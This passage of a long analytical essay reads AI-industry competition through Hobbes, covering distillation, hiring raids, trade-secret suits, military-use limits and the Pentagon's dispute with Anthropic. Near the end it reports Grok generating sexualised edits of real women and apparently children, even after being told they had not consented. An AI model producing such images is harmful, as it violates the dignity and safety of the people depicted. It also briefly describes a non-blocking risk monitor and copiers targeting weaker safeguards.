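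Musk's testimony is better evidence than anything in the Chinese cases, because he was speaking in court and heads the company concerned, but it is vague. He did not say how much xAI had copied, and he later told the court that it was standard practice to use other AIs "to validate your AI". Checking a model against a competitor's differs from training it on the competitor's answers. OpenAI made a similar defence in 2025, when Anthropic cut off its access to Claude. According to Particle News, Anthropic has since cut off other rivals' access to its coding tools, including xAI's.

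xAI is on both sides of the dispute. Mahmood lists it among the American companies that have accused Chinese developers of distillation. If xAI trained Grok partly on OpenAI's outputs and DeepSeek then trained on Grok's, as the agencies claim, DeepSeek may have picked up some of OpenAI's work second-hand.

American developers have treated xAI much more gently than the Chinese companies. Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from xAI's parent company in May, days after Musk's testimony. One reason for the difference is that Musk admitted to distillation but not to running thousands of fake accounts. Another is that xAI, as an American company, is within reach of American courts. Copying by DeepSeek also worries the US government in a way that copying by xAI does not. Still, the mild reaction to Musk, the only chief executive who has admitted to distillation under oath, suggests that developers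 are not simply applying a rule against training on a rival's answers.

### Whether the alliance counts against Hobbes

Hobbes predicted alliances against outsiders, and three American companies that help one another fend off Chinese competitors fit his description of confederates well. They gave up little, since none delayed a model, and each stood to benefit from the others' information.

The companies had one selfish reason not to share, which is that copiers may move on to competitors when one company's defences improve. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, its best generally available model, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. A developer interested only in beating its nearest rival might welcome that rival becoming the easier target. Warning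 the rival instead suggests that the companies see stronger Chinese competitors as a common problem, which makes them allies for as long as they think so. This is mild evidence against the pure version, in which AI companies can't cooperate reliably at all, but not against the other two.

Relations between the American and Chinese companies look more like Hobbes's picture of kings who watch one another's borders with no power above them. Anthropic has little prospect of enforcing its terms of service in a Chinese court, so it relies on blocking accounts and asking the US government for help. The Chinese government responds with threats of its own.

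Because competitors can copy a model by training on its answers, restricting its release may be less of a sacrifice than it appears. The company loses sales but also keeps competitors from training on the model. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public.

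## Hiring raids, trade-secret lawsuits and espionage

Even if a developer keeps a model from the public, the people who built it can leave for a rival. They know which training methods worked and which expensive experiments failed, and they take that knowledge with them. Hiring them also gives the rival skilled employees that the developer no longer has.

### Meta's recruiting drive in 2025

After its Llama 4 models disappointed in spring 2025, Meta set out to build a new research team quickly. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the team. On 30 June Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, named eleven other recruits in a memo to staff. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the start-up Sesame. Three more researchers had just left OpenAI's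 Zurich office for Meta.

The best-known figure for Meta's pay offers came from a competitor, OpenAI's Sam Altman. He said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was being "dishonest" and that only a few leadership roles came with offers of that size. Lucas Beyer, one of the three researchers from Zurich, said it was "fake news" that he had received a $100 million bonus.

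Journalists reported the size of some of Meta's individual offers. Bloomberg reported a package of more than $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's team for large AI models. The New York Times reported about $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher. The Wall Street Journal reported an offer of up to $1.5 billion over at least six years to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Meta called that description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned Meta down that summer but joined it in October. These figures are better evidence than Altman's remark, but they describe packages paid over years, largely in shares.

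Such offers can make sense without any wish to hurt a rival. Suppose a company spends $60 billion a year on computing power and a researcher finds a way to get the same results with 0.1% less. That saves $60 million a year, about as much as Deitke's reported package costs. (The $60 billion and the 0.1% are invented.)

After OpenAI lost staff, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, wrote to employees that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", and said the company was adjusting its pay. Altman told staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". Dario Amodei said Anthropic would not match individual offers, because it would be unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague.

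The Scale deal also damaged the rivals' relationship with a shared supplier. Scale had been preparing data for several developers, whose orders could reveal what they were working on. After Meta bought its stake, Google was reportedly pulling out, and OpenAI said it was phasing out its work with Scale. Hobbes would have called this diffidence, or distrust, since Meta didn't have to misuse its rivals' information for them to leave.

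### Who stayed and who left

WIRED reported in August 2025 that two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had returned to OpenAI after less than a month. Tulloch stayed for about eleven months. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he delayed his departure until Meta had launched Muse, its new family of models. These are only some of the reported departures, so they give a minimum count.

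Meta has also kept hiring, and in August 2026 it recruited Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines and returned to OpenAI earlier in the year. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, calls him the latest leading researcher to move between several rival laboratories. OpenAI has lost people to Meta but gained far more from Apple. Hundreds of Apple employees have moved to OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *Apple, OpenAI Head to Court in High-Stakes AI Trade Secret Fight* (2026).

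SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, published retention figures in May 2025. They give the share of employees who were still with a company two years after joining it:

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

The figures predate Meta's summer hiring drive, so they can't show its effect. They suggest that Meta, which was about to make the largest offers, already had more trouble keeping people than the companies it was hiring from. They also cover staff in general, and a laboratory with excellent retention can still lose the few people who matter most to a project.

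Researchers who change jobs spread useful techniques between companies, which makes it harder for any developer to stay far ahead. This keeps AI companies roughly equal, like the people in Hobbes's state of nature, who were equal enough that none of them could feel safe. A company that delays a model for safety's sake can therefore expect its rivals to catch up sooner than if its researchers never left. However, researchers who have worked at two or three laboratories know and may trust people at each, which probably helps with projects such as the joint paper on written reasoning.

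### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had poached its engineers and got them to bring confidential information, including source code. American law protects a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it that way. To win, xAI had to show more than that a secret had left the building. It had to show that OpenAI obtained the secret improperly, or used it knowing that someone else had.

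Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit in February 2026 but let xAI revise it. The second version focused on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI, and a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI wanted secrets about Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025, because OpenAI was "lagging" in methods that Li understood, including reinforcement learning. OpenAI said Li had never worked for it and that it had never acquired any of xAI's secrets.

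On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time for good. *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that she considered it routine to ask candidates about their previous work. If that were enough to infer wrongdoing, she wrote, employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that, in Lin's view, the complaint described at most passive receipt of information, which the law doesn't count as misappropriation.

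Lin dismissed the case because xAI's factual allegations, even if true, would not amount to a violation, so Lin didn't decide whether Li had revealed anything confidential. xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing. In July xAI gave notice that it would appeal the dismissal, and within hours OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs.

OpenAI called the suit "yet another front" in a campaign of harassment by Elon Musk, and its lawyers wrote that xAI was "failing in the marketplace and hemorrhaging talent". A company can use litigation to hurt a rival, since even a weak case takes up the defendant's money and attention. But xAI chose a method that a judge could stop, and when she ruled against xAI, the company appealed to a higher court.

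### Musk and Apple also sue OpenAI

Musk had also sued OpenAI in his own name. He co-founded it in 2015 as a non-profit, and he accused the company and Altman of "stealing a charity" by abandoning its original mission in order to enrich themselves. He sought $150 billion, but a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury settled a dispute over whether OpenAI's founders had broken their word, the kind that Hobbes thought nobody could settle without a common power.

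Apple's lawsuit may turn out to be more serious for OpenAI. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, two former Apple employees and io Products, a hardware company OpenAI had bought, accusing them of taking trade secrets. Judge Edward Davila has set the trial for 19 July 2027 (Sellers 2026, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle*). Apple is not a frontier developer and has not yet proved its claims in court. But Claims Journal describes the dispute as a cloud over OpenAI as it prepares to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. The planned listing gives OpenAI good reason to keep its recruiters away from other companies' confidential files.

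### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google who worked on its systems for training AI. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account. According to prosecutors, he copied text from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which kept Google from noticing the uploads. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

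While still at Google, Ding secretly negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports prosecutors' evidence that he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

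In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries a maximum sentence of 15 years per count, compared with 10 for trade-secret theft, and prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or someone acting for one. As evidence of this, they cited his application to a talent programme run by Shanghai's government, in which he said he wanted to help China reach an internationally competitive level of computing power.

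On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the rest, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and did not prove that Ding had deliberately colluded with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing against the remaining convictions.

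The courts have so far found that Ding stole Google's secrets to benefit himself and companies in China, while the Chinese government's involvement is only a suspicion. This distinction is easy to miss. When the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft in October, China Money Network still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage. The five are Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus, two of its funds and a related partnership. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* describes them as Ding's business network. The State Department didn't need a verdict against any of them, so the sanctions are a government accusation and not a finding of guilt.

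Ding's crime is strong evidence that Google's secrets are worth stealing. But neither of his Chinese companies was a frontier developer, so the case does not show a developer like DeepSeek or Alibaba planting a spy in a competitor's lab.

### The credit dispute over Navier–Stokes

The fight over credit for the Navier–Stokes result, which OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, is different because no court is well placed to resolve it. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who is employed by Anthropic, had been working on related problems for almost a year in a private collaboration. They made heavy use of both Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and had a breakthrough on 15 August.

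*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account, which begins on 1 September with rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI then set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. Its agents solved Navier–Stokes on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started, so that first agent must have started on 1 September or early the next morning, almost as soon as OpenAI heard the rumours. Buckmaster also says that OpenAI began after hearing about his work, so both sides agree that the rumours set off the effort.

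Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about whether OpenAI learned the method too. One way to win the prize is to show that the equations break down even when any outside force on the fluid is smooth. Buckmaster found it suspicious that both teams took this route, because he knew of almost nobody else who was trying it. But Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been developing the approach for years, and Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea. A large team of AI agents could have found it in the mathematical literature, though a tip about which route was working would still have saved them a lot of time.

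Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. He says he was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training. If OpenAI had trained on the drafts, it would have learned from what a rival's employee typed into its product, the reverse of distillation. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's private data. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company could not at first rule out that anonymised data from their use of Codex had helped to improve its models, but adds that there is no evidence proving the drafts had trained the model. OpenAI later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026).

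Buckmaster says OpenAI offered either to wait for him to publish before releasing its own result or to let him write the paper on OpenAI's result himself. He says Alpöge could not be a co-author because he worked for a competitor, and that he declined both offers. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's version, in which Alpöge was the one who would not talk, but in both versions OpenAI made a real offer to give up some priority. Both are also consistent with OpenAI wanting credit for its model and not wanting to share it with Anthropic.

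Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted to spend weeks turning their computer-checked proofs into something people could read, but they released rough versions because they feared that OpenAI would overtake them. This is what Hobbes called anticipation, acting first for fear of what a rival will do, and no contract or law could have reassured them. In November they went further than OpenAI had, with a proof that the equations break down even without an outside force. Terence Tao described the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

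### War or ordinary competition

Since 1872 California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, which forbid employees to join a competitor after they leave. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore resign from OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. In Britain, by contrast, Google DeepMind has reportedly used such agreements to keep some staff from working for rivals for up to a year.

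The description doesn't fit code or documents. Together, Ding's conviction for theft and Lin's ruling show that an engineer may take skill and experience to a new employer and talk about past work in an interview, but may not take the files. Mark Chen's burglary comparison is wrong because the researchers who left OpenAI had never belonged to it, and they agreed to go. Most of this section's disputes are therefore ordinary competition under law, however bitter the people involved sound. The Navier–Stokes quarrel comes closest to the other reading, because it concerns ideas and credit, which the law does little to regulate.

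Hiring raids are also poor evidence about whether developers could restrain themselves in other ways, because the law forbids them to agree to limit hiring from one another. In the 2000s Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and other technology companies secretly promised not to cold-call some of one another's employees. When a Google recruiter approached an Apple engineer in 2007, Steve Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, and Google decided to fire the recruiter within the hour. These rivals kept promises that no court would have enforced, which is some evidence against the strict view that competitors can't cooperate without an enforcer.

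The promises also held down the pay of the people they covered. The US Justice Department made the companies stop in 2010, and four of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of about 64,000 workers. Facebook, now Meta, was not part of the arrangement. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, said in a court declaration that Google had asked her in 2008 to limit Facebook's hiring of Google staff, and that she had refused.

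## Limits on military, surveillance and sexual uses

Developers can also restrain themselves by refusing to sell their models for particular purposes. At the end of 2023 OpenAI, Google and Meta all had rules against at least some military uses. By February 2025 OpenAI and Google had deleted theirs, and Meta had made an exception for the United States.

### How the bans on military use ended

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed "military and warfare". OpenAI kept a rule against using its service "to harm yourself or others", which still covered developing or using weapons. According to Verdict, a spokesperson said that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source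 software, and that the old wording had left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

Meta's rules for its open-weight Llama models forbade their use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Such a ban is hard to enforce on an open-weight model, because users can run it on their own computers. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on an older Llama model. Three days later, Meta announced that American defence and security agencies and their contractors could use Llama despite the ban.

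Google's pledge was the oldest, and Google gave up the most for it. In 2018 its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts that Google did not renew the contract and published AI principles. It promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and ruled out certain kinds of surveillance. On 4 February 2025 it removed both promises. Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* reports that Google cited a need to support the national security of "democracies".

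Each company had written its own ban and could delete it without asking anyone. The bans also cost the companies fairly little revenue at first, because the Pentagon was not yet buying much. As late as November 2024, Fortune (2024) described much of the military's work with generative AI as small projects and tests. None of the three old bans still prevented such work by July 2025, when the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

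### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was ahead of its rivals in military work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and a partnership with the data company Palantir had put it on classified networks. Google, OpenAI and xAI were still not on those networks in March 2026, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

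In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two of them. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon as "Secretary of War", ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each exception. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because the law has not caught up with the technology. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine millions of these records, each revealing little by itself, into a picture of anyone's life.

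In an invented example, an agency buys location records for 10 million people, and an analyst needs an hour to work out one person's habits. Covering everyone would take 5,000 analysts a full year, so the agency looks only at people it already suspects. If a model can do the work in a weekend, the agency can look at everyone without breaking any law. A clause that allows all lawful uses would therefore permit much of what Amodei was worried about.

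On weapons, he argued only that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets with no human involved. He thought fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" one day, and said the Pentagon had turned down Anthropic's offer to help make them more reliable.

The Pentagon also had a serious argument, that an elected government, unlike a software supplier, answers to voters and courts for how it fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company to request exceptions in real time, which no commander would want to do in the middle of an operation. But Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the military, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted different terms. Anthropic's refusal gave it no veto over the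 Pentagon as long as the Pentagon could buy what it wanted elsewhere.

### The government's retaliation

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. A senior official told Axios that the government would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price", according to Scientific American. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

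The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply the military and also provide much of Anthropic's computing power.

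The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower and covered only the use of Claude in certain Pentagon systems. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One, from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a sensitive system. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, addressed that law and the orders of 27 February. Lin had previously dismissed xAI's trade-secret case against OpenAI.

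Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing and read the statute too broadly. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but once a model is running on military systems, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what users type. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. In it, Michael complained that Anthropic had grown "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

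The second law, from 2018, is broader. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld Anthropic's exclusion under it by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic can't alter a model already in use, but it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't rely for ever on systems "trapped in amber". The majority also found that Anthropic was excluded for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions.

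Both courts had evidence for their view of the motive. Michael's memo supports Lin's view, while Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's, because it demanded that Anthropic sign, not that it stay quiet. The majority's reading is worse for other developers that might refuse a use, because the refusal itself could then justify a penalty. Judge Henderson warned in dissent that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

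On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued from three earlier cases that it would probably agree to rehear it. As of December 2026, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, and Lin has struck down the wider measures. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by that month. Meanwhile, other parts of the government were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model for security work.

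### What OpenAI, Google and xAI did

The day before the deadline, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company shared Anthropic's red lines. The next day, hours after Trump's order, he announced that OpenAI had its own agreement to put models on classified networks. He said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and provided for "human responsibility for the use of force". He later admitted that the deal had been "definitely rushed".

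OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer, and that it did not think Anthropic should be designated a supply-chain risk, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Secures Deal to Deploy AI Models on Pentagon’s Classified Networks*. OpenAI said it signed partly to "de-escalate things" between the Pentagon and the laboratories. Amodei still attacked OpenAI in the memo to staff that leaked a few days later. On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologised for the memo's tone.

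Employees went further than their companies. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to hold to the same two limits. In March a group of them filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit "in Their Personal Capacities", according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology. Microsoft, which invests in both Anthropic and OpenAI, filed its own brief there.

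Four technology trade associations also supported Anthropic. One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counts Google, Amazon and Meta among its members. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticised the appeal ruling for creating uncertainty for contractors. Companies that sell to the government have an obvious interest in limiting its power to blacklist suppliers, so this support is weak evidence of their views on autonomous weapons.

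### What the rivals' contracts allow

OpenAI has published parts of its contract with the Pentagon. They let the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes", the phrase that Anthropic rejected, within listed limits. One limit bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. But Pentagon policy allows autonomous weapons if they meet its requirements for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a senior review, and officials can rewrite that policy.

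After criticism, OpenAI added that the Pentagon shall not "intentionally" use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that this word was "the get out of jail free card right there". An agency that collects Americans' messages while looking for foreigners' could say that it had not intended to. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract really kept out intelligence agencies such as the NSA, as OpenAI had said it did. (Anthropic helps to fund a political group that Carson co-founded.)

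OpenAI's arrangement may be stronger than Anthropic's in how its limits are technically enforced. Altman told staff that OpenAI could build its own technical safeguards, and that the government would not force it to override a model that refused a task. Anthropic's limits were written terms without technical enforcement. Its version of Claude for national security had a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

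How well OpenAI's safeguards work depends on how often its models are allowed to refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that documents from a freedom-of-information lawsuit include a request for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon replied that the government had released drafts by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

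Less is known about Google and xAI. The Information reported in April that Google's classified agreement covers any lawful government purpose. The agreement says the system "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard in February, before Anthropic's deadline, and has published no limits of its own.

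| Company | Mass domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Who can stop a forbidden use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | Banned even where lawful | Banned if fully autonomous | A court, if Anthropic found out |
| OpenAI | Banned if intentional | Banned where law or policy requires human control | A court, or OpenAI's own safeguards |
| Google (as reported) | Discouraged without human oversight | Discouraged without human oversight | Unclear |
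| xAI (as reported) | Whatever the law allows | Whatever the law allows | A court, if the use is illegal |

### How far the limit was shared and who profited

OpenAI publicly agreed with Anthropic about both uses and put weaker versions of the limits in its contract. Google reportedly did something similar in even weaker wording. Neither was willing to lose the Pentagon's business over the limits, and xAI doesn't seem to have objected to anything. Hegseth knew this, and at the meeting on 24 February he told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had "never raised" such concerns.

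Anthropic's rivals then took over the classified work. DW reports that in May the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection to put their systems on classified networks. The agreements left out Anthropic, which had been the only one of the four laboratories on those networks at the start of the year. Some of the rivals would have joined the networks anyway, since the Pentagon had hired all four laboratories in 2025 and wanted several suppliers. Anthropic's refusal probably made their contracts earlier and bigger. The companies haven't published what the deals are worth.

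Losing the original contract was a small loss for Anthropic. It was worth at most $200 million, about five days of the rent that Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX for the Colossus 1 data centre. But the company told Lin's court that the full retaliatory measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than 100 business customers contacted it in alarm. One partner switched from Claude to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

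Lin's injunction in March prevented most of this damage, and some of the public took Anthropic's side. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after the deadline. By autumn Anthropic was preparing to go public at a very high valuation. Amodei could not have counted on any of this when he refused on 26 February, knowing of both threats. No other case so far shows a developer taking so large a risk to keep a limit.

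Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can restrain itself under pressure, but the strict version of the "war of all against all" view concerns whether rivals can rely on one another. OpenAI's conduct is mixed evidence on that question. It defended Anthropic when it could have stayed silent, although it also had a selfish reason to oppose a penalty that it might face next. But OpenAI also signed, which made Anthropic's refusal much easier for the Pentagon to withstand. If all four companies had refused the clause, the Pentagon would have had to compromise or do without the best American models.

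The pressure to give up the limit came from the state. Hobbes expected the state to end the war, and the state-backed version relies on it to make cooperation last. But a state strong enough to make every developer hold back can also order them all to go ahead, so people who want governments to restrain the race need a reason to think governments will do so.

### What the remaining limits permit

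Critics of all four companies say that the argument over two exceptions hides how much military work the companies do. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of documents, reports that the 2025 contracts with all four include identical language about refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". OpenAI also agreed to send engineers who could work alongside combat commands. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that such terms cast doubt on the companies' "firm red lines".

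Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of its models are narrow. They protect Americans from mass surveillance, but not people in other countries, and they cover only weapons that take humans "out of the loop entirely". If a model proposed 1,000 targets a day, one officer could approve them all in under six hours by spending 20 seconds on each. The system would not be fully autonomous, because a human would have made every decision.

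The Wall Street Journal reported in March that American forces had used Claude in their bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". This use did not breach Trump's order, which gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, and neither of Anthropic's two exceptions clearly forbade it. The Intercept reports that an American airstrike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in that strike, he said he didn't know.

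Amodei responds to this kind of criticism by saying that Anthropic supports the armed forces of democracies and does not choose their targets. He says its two exceptions concern broad areas of use and leave individual operations to the military. During the war he promised to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the transition was complete, so that soldiers would not lose important tools during combat. An Anthropic executive had also asked Palantir about Claude's part in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but Anthropic denied that the question was meant as an objection.

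His position is consistent, because Anthropic never promised to stay out of war. But it answers the charge of hypocrisy better than the charge that the limits are weak. Anthropic can't see whether the military used its model in a particular strike, so it can't see whether the military used it for mass surveillance either. Its limits therefore depend on the honesty of a customer that spent months trying to remove them.

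### Child sexual abuse and the Grok scandal

Developers agree much more readily on a limit when the law already imposes it. In April 2024 the child-protection charity Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human published principles for keeping generative AI from producing sexual images of children. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, Stability AI, Civitai and Metaphysic signed them. xAI and DeepSeek did not sign.

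The signatories promised to keep child sexual abuse material out of their training data, test whether their models can produce it, and report on their progress. Under the principles, developers should also keep innocent pictures of children separate from adult pornography in training data, because a model can combine what it learns from the two.

These promises take effort to carry out, but they don't require a company to give up lawful business. Making or possessing such images is a serious crime in the United States, Britain and many other countries, and no large customer will leave a developer for refusing to produce them, so a company that keeps the promise has little to fear from a rival that breaks it. The companies have never agreed on sexual content involving adults, where the law allows more. xAI introduced a "spicy" mode for Grok's image and video generator in August 2025. Two months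 later, Altman said that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, but OpenAI then postponed the plan.

In late December 2025 users of X, Musk's social network, discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. They only had to ask in a public reply, and Grok posted the result there. Some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The second estimate is much less precise because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample.

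xAI responded slowly. On 9 January 2026 it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which left the standalone Grok app free to use. On 14 January X said it had stopped all users from editing real people into revealing clothes. Reuters reporters tested Grok again a few weeks later and found that it still sometimes produced such images, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented.

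Governments did most of the enforcement. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general and the European Commission followed within two weeks. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 had made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, but platforms did not have to remove them on request until May 2026.

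Rival developers did much less. The companies that had signed the 2024 principles made no visible joint response. WIRED had also reported in December that users were getting two of the rivals' own products, ChatGPT and Gemini, to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures.

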